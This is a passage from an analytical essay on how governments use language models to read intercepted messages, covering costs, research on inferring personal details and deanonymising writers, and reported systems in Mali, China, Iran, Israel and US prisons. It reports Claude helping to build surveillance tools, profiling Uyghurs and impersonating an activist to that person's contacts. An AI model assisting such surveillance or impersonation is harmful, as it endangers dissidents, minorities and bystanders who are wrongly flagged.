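Officers still have to check the conversations that the models flag. If the larger model flags one in a hundred of its 5 million conversations, officers would have 50,000 to check each day. At five minutes each, that would take about 520 officers working every day of the year. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost $52 million, almost four times as much as the models. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that what the models produce "will always require that human to double-, triple-check", as ExecutiveGov reported. Kosiba was talking about compliance with the law, but an agency also needs the checks if it wants to avoid raiding the wrong house.

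So labour is again the main cost, but later in the process. An agency could save this money by checking less. The number of false alarms among the 50,000 depends on accuracy and can't be worked out from prices.

### Chips as a limit

The price lists also apply only if the agency can buy computing from a company like any other customer. An agency with secret material generally can't, because it isn't allowed to send the material over the public internet to a commercial data centre. It needs the chips inside its own closed networks.

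In 2026 American spy agencies did not have enough advanced chips. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report from May, the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for more chips and the buildings to house them. Congress still had to agree, and the administration was meanwhile moving $800 million from other uses to get some capacity sooner. The CIA, the NSA and other agencies on the classified networks could not use or even test the newest versions of ChatGPT, which needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Those chips require liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity.

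More money would not have fixed this quickly, because a supplier can't simply reassign a commercial building. Classified data centres are physically separate from ordinary ones and have stricter security. As a stopgap, the White House allowed the NSA to keep using Anthropic's Mythos model, which could also run on the previous generation of chips. The newspaper described AI as particularly valuable for finding intercepts that people had overlooked, which suggests that the agencies want the chips partly for the unread backlog.

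OpenAI cited this shortage in a letter urging the government to reserve computing capacity in advance, much as it stockpiles petroleum. OpenAI would benefit from such a purchase, so the letter is better evidence of what the company wants than of how bad the shortage was.

The shortage affected the strongest models, but much weaker ones are enough for triage. Reading 75 billion tokens in a day means reading about 870,000 a second. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that one machine with eight Nvidia chips took in about 74,000 tokens a second when running its V3 model, though more than half of that was text the system had already processed and saved. Even if a machine managed only 30,000 new tokens a second, about thirty machines would be enough for the whole country in the example. Today's small models need less computing per token than V3 did. Some open-weight models still need large machines: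 Yotta Labs (2026), a company that rents out computing, says that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in practice needs a full eight-chip machine to run even one copy. But a government that can tap its phone network can afford thirty such machines.

Chips therefore limit how well an agency can read messages more than whether it can read them at all. They also matter more to an agency like the NSA, which collects from much of the world, than to a government interested in its own population. A country under export controls may have to use older chips and smaller models, and would miss more hints and irony.

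### Cheaper surveillance or a new kind?

People who have worked with interception for a long time can reasonably see all this as the old business at a lower price. Clerks transcribed calls, officers sorted letters, and archivists kept card indexes of who knew whom. Kosiba told an audience that the NSA had been using AI for decades and aimed to help its analysts, not replace them, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. On this view the existing rules on warrants and oversight need enforcing more than rewriting. (Kosiba also called the recent change "transformative", because of what the models can now do, so he is at best half a witness for it.)

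Schneier thinks language models change the kind of surveillance that is possible, not just its speed. An agency could work out an organisation's structure by looking for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, and then for whoever those people relay the instructions to. It could identify a person's confidants by looking at whom they tell secrets. Privacy International goes further, suggesting that the new tools may matter as much for surveillance as the public's move onto an unencrypted internet in the 1990s. That comparison is hard to test while the agencies keep their uses secret, and the group often qualifies its own findings with "appear to" and "likely".

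Some of Schneier's examples are less new than they look. Analysts have long used phone records to chart organisations without knowing what was said on the calls. Content also shows whether a man contacting six people is giving them orders or inviting them to dinner, but a patient officer with a wiretap could have learned that too.

Few governments could recruit 87,000 readers, trust them and keep them quiet, and any of those readers might refuse or talk to a journalist. A government with thirty machines and a small staff has far fewer people who might object. The lower price may also lead to more reading. Woolf cites figures from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, which show that the cost per token fell by more than half between April and October 2026 while its customers' total spending rose.

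The ability to search old messages is the strongest argument that surveillance with language models differs in kind from surveillance by human readers. Human readers remember what they were told to look for. If the Stasi had read every letter in March for signs of escape plans, and wanted to know in December who had first mentioned a strike, somebody would have had to read the letters again. In the example country, rereading a year of messages would occupy the 87,000 readers for another year. Luna could do it for about $3.2 million, and an index could answer many such questions for a few cents. No realistic number of extra staff would have let an agency search everyone's old messages for something new every morning. An agency can search only the messages it has kept in readable form, so a rule requiring it to delete them after a month would restrict these searches far more than any likely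 rise in the price of tokens.

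## What a language model can infer from a person's messages

Searches of stored messages mostly find what people wrote, but a language model can also infer things they never mentioned by combining small clues with what it learned in training.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough attempt to measure how well language models infer personal details from text. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours noting what each writer's comments revealed about eight attributes, such as age, income and place of birth. They then gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4, the most accurate, matched the human notes with its first guess 85 percent of the time. Its accuracy was highest for sex (98 percent), followed by 86 percent for location and 72 percent for occupation, and lowest for income (63 percent). The researchers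 estimated that using the models cost a hundredth as much as paying human readers.

In one of their examples, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns. Commercial anonymising software removes place names but leaves clues like this one. After the researchers ran such software on all the comments, GPT-4 still got about 55 percent of the locations right.

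The 85 percent figure shows that a model could infer most of what a careful human reader could, but it doesn't measure how much an average person reveals. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the notes were true. The researchers also counted only attributes they could infer themselves with some confidence, and they chose forums where people tend to talk about their lives.

### Personal details

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had donated their complete ChatGPT histories and filled in a survey, so the researchers had true answers to check a model's inferences against. People write to a chatbot without an audience in mind, so the text is probably closer to private chat than Reddit posts are, though it still differs from messages to a friend. The researchers removed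 messages in which users described themselves, then had Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, infer each person's age group, gender and country from the rest.

An F1 score combines how often the model is right when it puts someone in a group with the share of the group's members it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Llama's F1 scores were 0.86 on country, 0.76 on gender and 0.51 on age, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When Llama got gender or country right, the first 5 percent of a person's history was usually enough.

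Clues to *location* include language, currency, slang and the names of shops or tram lines. The model could place many of the Brazilians by their Portuguese. It placed only about half of the Pakistani users correctly, and often mistook those who wrote fluent English about software for Americans or Britons. People who write about a town they have left or are only visiting can also mislead it.

*Age* shows in mentions of exams, children or pensions. Llama also treated an interest in current technology as a sign of youth, and it recognised none of the 59 users aged 45 or over as being in that age group. Similarly, it associated technical questions with men and recognised only half of the women as women. A stronger model might do better, but more text would not necessarily have corrected these assumptions, because Llama already had users' whole histories.

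People reveal their *occupation* through jargon, shift patterns and complaints about customers. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could infer 21 personal attributes, including occupation, from 240 invented conversations. One model played a troubled person, using details from a US health survey and instructions to keep personal information private, and another played a supportive chatbot. A third model saw only the transcripts. It gave an occupation for 108 conversations and was right in 65 percent of them. It said whether the person had children for 117 and was right in 93 percent. Someone who lives with a nurse may also talk a lot about hospitals, so a model could infer the wrong occupation.

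For *health*, the clues range from medicines and appointments to bad sleep and missed work. In the same experiment, the model correctly inferred current or past mental health conditions in about 220 of the 240 conversations. That result flatters the method, because the role-player's instructions said it was going through a difficult period. The invented patients revealed how depressed they were in 86 percent of conversations, against 27 percent in a set of real counselling transcripts. (They gave away their age and sex much less often than real patients did.)

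Results from real patients' writing were weaker. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, the models' scores would rank a patient with depression above one without it about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. Models missed one depressed patient who had written defensively, to make a good impression, and another who had given superficial answers. Many ordinary text messages are superficial in the same way.

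*Political leaning* may be what a repressive government most wants to know. Clues include someone's choice of news sources and whether they call an event a riot or an uprising. Zaman and Garimella had Llama use the ChatGPT histories of 212 of the Indian users to infer how they voted in the 2024 election. It scored 0.52, its lowest score on the six attributes tested on that group. Sarcasm and quotations from opponents can confuse a model, and many people rarely write about politics. But guessing a vote is harder than guessing whether someone broadly dislikes the government, so the score may understate what a state could learn.

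### Relationships and chains of command

A language model can also infer people's relationships from their messages. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes a test on the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. For each employee, the researchers gave a model every email the person had sent or received and asked it to describe everyone the person was writing to. Without further hints, the model correctly found that one man was having an affair with a coworker.

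The clues in such cases include pet names, shared errands and who hears bad news first. They can suggest a romance but don't prove one, since old friends may write like a couple and some couples may write only about practical matters such as groceries. The Enron find was striking, but we can't tell from one correct find how often a model would mistake a friendship for an affair.

Working out who gives instructions to whom is harder. A model can look for commands, deadlines, requests for permission and reports that a job is done. But a polite boss may write "could you possibly", and a secretary may pass on orders without having any authority. *The Shape of Power* (2026) compared six models with human readers of French and Egyptian Arabic dialogues. The models and readers agreed fairly well on what kind of relationship two people had and how familiar they were, but much less on differences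 in power and status. Some of this disagreement may reflect real ambiguity, because people perceive power differently.

This is a problem for Schneier's idea of mapping an organisation by following its instructions. An agency would have months of messages and their metadata, which should help. But a mistake could put the person who forwards the messages at the top of the organisation chart.

### Finding the person behind an anonymous account

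An agency that intercepts a phone's messages often knows whose phone it is, but it is less likely to know who runs an anonymous channel or forum account. To find out, it can have a model compare the posts with known people's writing or with facts about them.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system to link online accounts to their owners and tested it on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. They took 987 profiles from LinkedIn, where people list their jobs under their real names, and searched for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model summarised what every account revealed about its owner. The system turned the summaries into embeddings and picked the 100 accounts nearest to each LinkedIn profile. A second model chose the most likely match or none, and a stronger one checked the choice and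 gave a confidence rating.

*Precision* is the share of the system's matches that are correct. Accepting only very confident matches raises precision but finds fewer people. With the bar set for 90 percent precision, the share of people found fell slowly as the pool of candidates grew:

| Candidates | People correctly matched |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 89,000 | 55% |
| 1 million (projected) | 45% |
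| 100 million (projected) | 27% |

The projections are rough because they only extend the trend. At 99 percent precision, the system matched 45 percent of people in the full pool, though the paper gives 33 percent for the same setting in its comparison of pool sizes. An older method, which compares fixed features such as employers and cities, matched 0.1 percent.

These people were easier to find than most. All of them had publicly linked their two accounts, and the researchers had deleted the links for the test. Someone trying to stay anonymous would presumably give away less. In another experiment, users who revealed more were much easier to match. The researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between two sets of film forums and tried to match the halves using only opinions about films. At 90 percent precision, they matched 3 percent of users who had mentioned just one film in both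 halves, but 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In these tests, the right account was also always in the pool. Using other Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could find about 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. That estimate is fragile because the researchers had only about 5,000 accounts without a match on which to count mistakes. Among 100,000 accounts, ten would have a match, and the system would find about one of them. If it made one mistake per 5,000 accounts, it would also produce about 20 wrong names.

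A model with web search doesn't need a prepared pool of candidates. Lermen and colleagues gave one the anonymised profiles of 338 Hacker News users, and it named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used 822 invented interviews about work, each based on public facts about a real person. The five best of its 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of interviews. Two of those five used open-weight models, which an agency could run without a company monitoring its use. For six of the set-ups, 89 to 97 percent of the high-confidence answers were right.

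Removing names from the text helped little. Software masked the names in a sample of 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the person, and at least one model could still do so in 85 percent of them. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job together with a project and a date. But everyone in the test had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves, so the results don't apply to people with little public presence. Errors could also hurt bystanders, because when the right name appeared in the search results and a model failed to choose it, the model usually named a specific wrong person.

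Ordinary chat led to fewer identifications. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) selected 30 ChatGPT conversations for their private content, masked the names, and gave the conversations to a model with web search. They could confirm one identity, from a group of at most 12 possible users. The model had combined an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the dates of events in the person's career.

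### Writing style and short messages

Punctuation, favourite phrases and sentence rhythm can identify a writer even when the content doesn't. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a test on film reviews and blogs in which a model picked the right author from ten candidates about 85 percent of the time.

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her as the author of a text without a list of candidates. Her article *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* reports that it did so with text from her school days and from genres in which she had never published. One passage of 125 words was enough, though she conceded that it was plainly the start of a political column, which narrowed the range of possible authors (quoted in Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*). ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different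 writer. Another journalist, Megan McArdle, found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished novel to identify her (FlowingData, *writing style as your digital fingerprint*, 2026). The blogger Patrick Stevens, who describes himself as one of the most minor internet personalities, got the same result as Piper and calls it "absolutely terrifying" in *claude knows who you are*.

These are anecdotes from people who have published a lot. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude could not identify people with no published writing under their real names. A state might not face this limit. If it has stored a population's messages with the phone numbers attached, it has writing samples from people who have never published anything, and could compare an anonymous leaflet with those samples.

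It is uncertain how well that would work, because private messages differ from nearly all the text in these experiments. The interviewees in Wen and Li's test produced about 800 words each, while a text message may have twenty. Friends also leave out what the other person already knows, as in "same place, usual time", whereas people writing in public explain themselves to strangers. Friends use nicknames, private jokes and sometimes agreed code words, which a later section covers. Autocorrect and predictive text probably make their writing styles harder to tell apart.

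On the other hand, people are less guarded in private, and an agency can read thousands of their messages together, along with the replies and the metadata. The length of a chat may also matter less than expected. In Wang and colleagues' invented chats, which had between 6 and 34 messages from the user, differences in length explained only about 4 percent of the variation in how many attributes the model could infer. But apart from the Enron emails, none of these experiments tried to profile people from messages they had sent one another, so the percentages don't apply directly to intercepted texts.

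### Five harmless messages

Suppose a woman called Mira sends her cousin these messages over one week, and a model with web search reads them together:

| Message | Inference | Step behind it |
|---|---|---|
| "Nights again till Thursday. They've put the incubators in the corridor while they paint." | She works on the newborn ward of the city hospital. | Night shifts and incubators suggest a newborn ward. The city has two, and only one hospital has announced building work. |
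| "Tram gave up at the brewery so I walked the last ten minutes home. Our whole street smells of malt." | She lives just beyond the brewery. | The tram map shows which streets are ten minutes further along the line, and the smell rules out those upwind. |
| "Can you bring the big pot on Sunday? Samira has the folding tables." | She is helping to arrange a gathering on Sunday. | A big pot and extra tables suggest food for more people than fit in a flat. |
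| "Same hall as last time. Use the back door, they've dug up the pavement in front." | It will be at the hall on Mill Road. | The council's list of roadworks includes only two streets with a public hall. |
| "Not before five, let the football crowd clear." | It will start soon after five. | The local team plays at home that afternoon. The stadium is near Mill Road, which also settles which hall she means. |

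All of these inferences could be right and the model could still misjudge what Mira is doing, which is planning her niece's birthday party. Suppose the city's nurses are in a pay dispute, and an officer has asked the model who is organising a strike. Mira looks like a good answer because she is a nurse who has booked a hall, wants people to use the back door and is waiting for the street to empty. Nothing in her five messages rules out a strike meeting, but the only reason to suspect one is the officer's question.

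## Surveillance systems known to use language models

Mira and the officer are invented, but several governments now have software that writes this kind of profile. In most documented cases, the software reads public material, such as tweets and news articles, which anyone can collect without a warrant or a cable tap. Only a few cases involve private messages. Large chat groups are somewhere between public and private.

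Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes the Russian takeovers of WhatsApp accounts. The report also covers surveillance operations that the company found among its users between January and July of that year.

### Mali's Lakana 360

Lakana 360, the Malian system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards, is the clearest known case of a state using a language model on a whole population's private messages. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of Mali's mobile operators for the state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État (ANSE).

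An officer enters a phone number, and a language model writes an intelligence dossier on the person who uses it. Other parts of the platform infer secret meetings, match people against the national biometric register and recognise a voice when it turns up on a different SIM card. Voice recognition could defeat people's frequent practice of changing SIM cards to escape a list of selectors. The platform also flags users of encryption and of VPNs, which hide the sites a person visits. ANSE may still be unable to read someone's WhatsApp messages, but using WhatsApp could be enough to attract attention.

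Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records, and the platform's designer intended to get around this requirement. The component that writes dossiers at first required a warrant. According to Anthropic, that requirement was removed "at the operator's request", where "operator" seems to mean the designer rather than a phone company. The warrant check is now off by default, and the component can keep its data indefinitely. The US State Department and human-rights researchers have documented that Mali's security services detain and abduct opposition figures and journalists.

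The designer was the lone Claude subscriber mentioned earlier, probably an independent consultant in Bamako. Claude helped to design and write the software, but the model that writes the dossiers runs on the service's own computers, so closing the consultant's account did not stop the platform. (One sentence in the report has the consultant directing Claude to generate the dossiers. The overview says that Claude was not used to analyse them, which fits better with a platform that runs entirely on local models.)

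Anthropic's account is good evidence of what the consultant built, because the company could see the work in progress. There is much less evidence of how well the system works. Anthropic doesn't name the local model or identify anyone whom ANSE arrested because of a dossier. Many of the calls are presumably in Bambara, Mali's most widely spoken language, which has little text online. A model that reads French well might interpret them poorly.

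### Chat groups and the Uyghurs in Syria

A second operation started from group chats. Someone working in Chinese extracted messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, using tools other than Claude, and then gave Claude the text to analyse. The aim was to find Uyghurs in Syria, and people with access to Uyghur fighters who had recently joined the new Syrian army. (The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in western China. The Chinese government designates these fighters' units as terrorists.)

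Claude linked each person's accounts across platforms, mapped their contacts and wrote structured profiles in Chinese. The profiles covered what might make someone easy to recruit, such as money trouble, separation from family or disillusionment. The operator also picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang. The Chinese police could use that information to put pressure on the relatives, whereas a private spy in Syria could do nothing with it.

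The operator then tried to recruit some of these people, offering payment for reports on the units. Over several days Claude drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they arrived and advised the operator on what to say next. It also formatted the results, which Anthropic suspects were for a case officer. Claude declined some requests, including requests for help with covert interrogation.

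The operator, who spoke no Arabic and could not judge the drafts, had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert and criticise the dialect, military terms and psychology. This check is weak because a model may well miss its own mistakes on a second reading, but it meant the operation did not have to hire anyone who knew Arabic.

Some of the messages may not have been private. The collector must have had an account in each WhatsApp group or access to a member's device, and Anthropic doesn't say which. Some of the groups may have admitted anyone with a link, and many Telegram channels are open to all. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. It doesn't report whether anyone accepted the money.

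### Chinese and Iranian offices that read mostly public posts

Other offices used Claude for the daily work of junior analysts. Anthropic describes six that worked mainly from public material:

| Office | What it gave Claude | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Religious-affairs intelligence desk, China | Material in several languages on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Dossiers with set headings for scandals and for "grab handles", meaning leverage |
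| City cyber-police unit, China | Online posts and results from a government surveillance database | Daily reports on politically sensitive incidents |
| Police-academy student, China | Material for a report on suppressing unrest | Ten private citizens to place under "control" |
| Local state security bureau, China | Publications of civil-society groups | Daily briefings on dissidents abroad |
| Probable government contractor, China | 15 to 30 or more news articles a day | Briefings that scored each item for political sensitivity |
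| Domestic security unit, Iran | 155,216 tweets | 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor |

The Chinese offices passed their reports to supervisors or government clients, who could act on them. The state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. "Control" of the ten citizens could mean stopping them before they filed a complaint with the authorities, summoning them for questioning, or watching their movements and communications. In this last case, the police use public posts to help choose whose private messages to read.

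Private text may also have reached the language model more directly. The cyber-police unit queried a surveillance database whose contents Anthropic doesn't describe, and the religious-affairs desk covered WeChat, which carries both public articles and private chats.

The overview's most striking claim about staffing is that that desk once consisted of many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. The detailed account shows one person running four lines of work at once, but it doesn't include an earlier headcount or describe how much work an "investigation" involved, and filling in a template about a well-known cardinal takes far less work than investigating a stranger.

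Iran's offices combined the two kinds of material more openly. The unit that analysed the tweets belonged to a seven-department organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or about 17 a day. A second unit, in Qom, used Claude to build a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks. Both units sent data to a central system called Arman, where a person's file held their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social accounts, and included a tab marked "action".

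In a separate Iranian case, the operator used a copy of a private Telegram group with 244 members, exported the same day. The operator built software for it that analysed, among other things, the connections between members. This is one of the few cases in which private messages were clearly used as input, but Claude's contribution was to the software, and mapping a group's members doesn't require reading their messages closely.

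(An opposition group appears to have gone further. An operation that Anthropic links to the exiled People's Mojahedin copied an activist's Telegram account, had Claude chat with the activist's contacts in that person's name, and analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of people in Iran.)

The security company Recorded Future (2026) also lists domestic repression among the uses of AI that Tehran prioritized, and adds that sanctions have held back Iran's own development of the technology. That might explain why Iranian security units were using an American company's model, even though they had to break the company's rules to access it.

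Governments can also buy such a service. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it connects to S2T, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The user gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25, and Claude estimated each writer's location, political leaning and demographic group (such as "clerical", "military" or "youth"), with a confidence rating for each. The project was still a pilot. It closely matched a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023.

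### Israel's model trained on Palestinian conversations

Israel has gone further than these offices by training a language model on the conversations it intercepts. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, was building a system to answer officers' questions about particular people.

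Unit 8200 had wanted to use ChatGPT, but OpenAI refused to let it run the model inside the unit's closed network. Existing models also handled formal written Arabic much better than the spoken dialects, which seldom appear online but were plentiful in the unit's recordings. A source told +972 Magazine that the training text totaled 100 billion words and came partly from surveillance. That is about 18,000 words for every Palestinian in Gaza and the West Bank.

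Most of those conversations had no intelligence value. A call to tell a friend to come outside because someone is waiting by the school is useless to an analyst, but it helps a model learn how people talk. Collecting everyone's calls therefore benefits an agency even if it never investigates most of the speakers. The collection is also hard to undo, because deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

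The evidence that the project existed is strong. Three security sources confirmed it, and an officer who introduced himself as its leader had described it at a public conference in 2024. He said the team collected all the Arabic data Israel had ever held. But the model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the sources could not say how the army would use it.

The Israeli army was already using smaller language models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and sort them. According to two of +972 Magazine's sources, it used these models to find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. One source said the army had also used models to predict who might throw stones during a raid. Another tool, which seems to have been a keyword filter, searched for words that indicate "troublemaking".

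Army commanders in the West Bank acted on the results. They no longer had to know Arabic or wait for Unit 8200's translators, and could pick suspects from growing lists. "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month", one source said. Several sources added that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months, can be renewed and involves no charge or trial. These sources were less worried about the models' accuracy than about the number of arrests the models made possible. The article attributes all of this to unnamed sources and gives no figures for the increase in arrests. The army declined to answer specific questions and said that professionals apply its tools rigorously.

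Lawfare, a national-security law site, summarises an August 2025 investigation by the Guardian and +972 which found that Unit 8200 had been storing intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud service since 2022. The unit had concluded that its own computers could not "bear the weight of an entire population's phone calls". By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers, some of which may not have been calls. Human Rights Watch (2025) relays the investigation's claims that officers used the archive to choose bombing targets in Gaza and to find material for blackmailing or detaining people in the West Bank.

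Microsoft found evidence for parts of this account in its own review. In September 2025 its president announced that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* reports that Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings, within days of the August story, and planned to use Amazon instead.

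An archive of calls doesn't prove that a language model is used to analyze them. The closest link is an Associated Press report, carried by Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, that the military transcribes and translates intercepted calls and texts, then cross-checks the results with its own AI systems for choosing airstrike targets. Ynetnews' *Like ChatGPT, only secret* describes an army chatbot called Genie, which retrieves passages from operational systems and answers commanders' questions about them. An agency would use the same method to query its stored messages, but the example given is a question about which unit first raided a hospital, and nothing public connects Genie to intercepted calls.

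A documentary shown in Venice in September 2026 presented 24 anonymous members of the Israeli military and intelligence services speaking about AI-assisted targeting and phone tracking in Gaza (Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026)). Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues that AI helped Israel kill more Palestinians than ever before by producing targets at unprecedented speed. If true, this is far graver than anything else in this section, but targeting software isn't necessarily a language model. Whether Unit 8200 ever used its large model remains secret.

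### Prison phone calls in the United States

American prisons have monitored private conversations on a large scale for years. A recorded voice usually warns both people that the prison is recording the call, and prisoners who want to talk to their families have little choice but to accept.

The older tools work much like the keyword filters of the 2000s. The Marshall Project (2025), a criminal justice news organisation, describes Verus, which LEO Technologies began marketing in 2017. Amazon's software transcribes calls, and Verus flags listed words for staff. During the pandemic, at least three states used it to look for mentions of coronavirus, which shows how easily a system bought to catch crime can be used for other purposes.

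In 2023, Securus, one of the largest prison phone companies, began building models from its archive of calls. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, which draws on a 2025 report in MIT Technology Review, says the company trained one of them on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. The system is meant to detect talk of possible crimes while a call is in progress. The company's president, Kevin Elder, says it can also analyse video calls, texts and emails. It passes what it flags to human agents, who decide what to do next.

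Securus had spent about a year testing a wider version of its model at places it would not name. Nearly all of this information comes from Securus, which sells the product, so it is weak evidence that the model can tell a planned crime from a joke or a boast, though it is good evidence that the model exists. Like Unit 8200, Securus trained its model on calls recorded for another purpose, from people who could hardly refuse.

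More institutions have since shown interest in such tools, though not always in language models. The sheriff's office in New Orleans plans to use AI to monitor calls from the parish jail, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026). In July 2026, LEO Technologies launched a product that identifies callers by voice, to catch prisoners who use someone else's phone code. Stan notes in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (2026) that the company stresses safeguards and human review in its press release, but on its product page invites customers to upload any voice sample and search all conversations for it.

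Such searches can reach people who have never been in prison. In October 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked companies about software to build voice profiles from the millions of calls by detainees that it already holds. Manríquez (2026, *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*) reports that the profiles would include the voices of the people who answered. When a company asked how long ICE would keep them, ICE said it had not yet decided. This was a request for information, and ICE may not have bought anything.

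### What British and American agencies have disclosed

No published account of a British or American intelligence agency's system is as detailed as the one from Mali. The agencies readily talk about AI, but in general terms. According to Privacy International, the heads of the CIA and of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information "in a sea of data". They did not say whether the data included anyone's messages.

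+972 Magazine mentions a CIA tool, similar to ChatGPT, for analysing publicly available information, and says that British agencies are building their own language models. Former American and British officials told its reporters that Israel takes greater risks in bringing AI into intelligence analysis. They may be right, but they were comparing Israel with their own former employers.

The best evidence that the NSA uses a language model to read intercepted private messages is indirect. It combines the agency's permission to keep using Mythos during the chip shortage with the New York Times's remark about overlooked intercepts. It doesn't show how many messages the model reads or what analysts do with the results.

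Privacy International thinks that agencies can probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and identify targets. It also notes that in 2025 Britain gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund another £330 million over four years for technology with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. Amazon has reportedly hosted data for the British agencies under a contract that became public in 2021. The funding and the contract are consistent with large-scale machine reading, but also with many other uses of computers. A later section covers the group's complaint that British rules exempt the agencies from much AI regulation.

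American immigration officials have been more open about their surveillance, at least of public posts. In early 2025 the government reportedly began using AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke".

The journalist James Ball, who worked on the Guardian's Snowden stories, spoke to current and former police and to former intelligence officers from several countries for *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026). He concludes that the technology for industrial-scale surveillance already exists and is widely used. The article opens with an invented scenario in which FBI bots gain the trust of protesters and join their Signal groups. It also recounts how the NSA struggled after the Snowden leaks to show Congress that its mass collection had worked. The main success the agency could offer was detecting a single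 donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. One explanation is that it had a backlog of material nobody had read.

### Fewer analysts, familiar targets

The systems reduced the need for staff by different amounts. Claude replaced a team of engineers in Mali, an Arabic translator in the Syrian operation and several report writers in China. None of the systems replaced the people who act on the reports. Soldiers still make the arrests in the West Bank, and prison staff still decide whether a flagged call matters. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that the users were "automating parts of the job", which seems roughly accurate.

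Speed is harder to judge because almost nobody reports how long the work took before. Translating a reply while the other person waits is clearly faster than sending it to a language centre. In 2010, one competent clerk could have written a daily briefing from thirty news articles, so the gain there was probably in cost.

Klein also thinks AI has made state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The lists support this, since China was watching Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and Iran its exiles, long before they had language models. But governments can now extend surveillance to less prominent people in the same groups. The Chinese offices profiled cardinals and well-known dissidents, but also private believers and ten people who might file a complaint. In Mali, an officer can get a dossier on anyone with a phone by typing in the number. Governments may no longer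 have to choose which members of a disfavoured group to investigate.

### Who supplied the evidence

Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do, which journalists usually can't. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds suspicious activity through its own detection tools and staff, tips from partners and public sources. It can't see work done with other models, and Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open-source ones when the company's safeguards hindered them. The offices it caught may therefore be the less careful ones, or the ones without good models of their own. Its surveillance cases include no British or American agencies, but that isn't evidence about what those agencies do.

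The company also chose which cases to publish, and says it picked the most notable and novel, so counting them is a poor way to learn which countries do this most. It has an interest in looking vigilant, but it also admits in the report that its safeguards failed in several cases, which makes its account easier to believe. Outsiders can't check the conversations it relies on. Its confidence about who was behind them also varies, from low for the Syrian operation to high for the Iranian units.

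The Israeli sources behind the leaks worked with the systems they described and could say how commanders used them, but each saw only part of the picture, and readers can't judge their reliability because they are anonymous. Vendors know their products best but have the most reason to exaggerate what they can do. The three kinds of source rarely describe the same system, so they seldom confirm one another, though the S2T brochure and Microsoft's review are exceptions. No one has published how often any of these language models flagged the wrong person.

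## False alarms and missed messages

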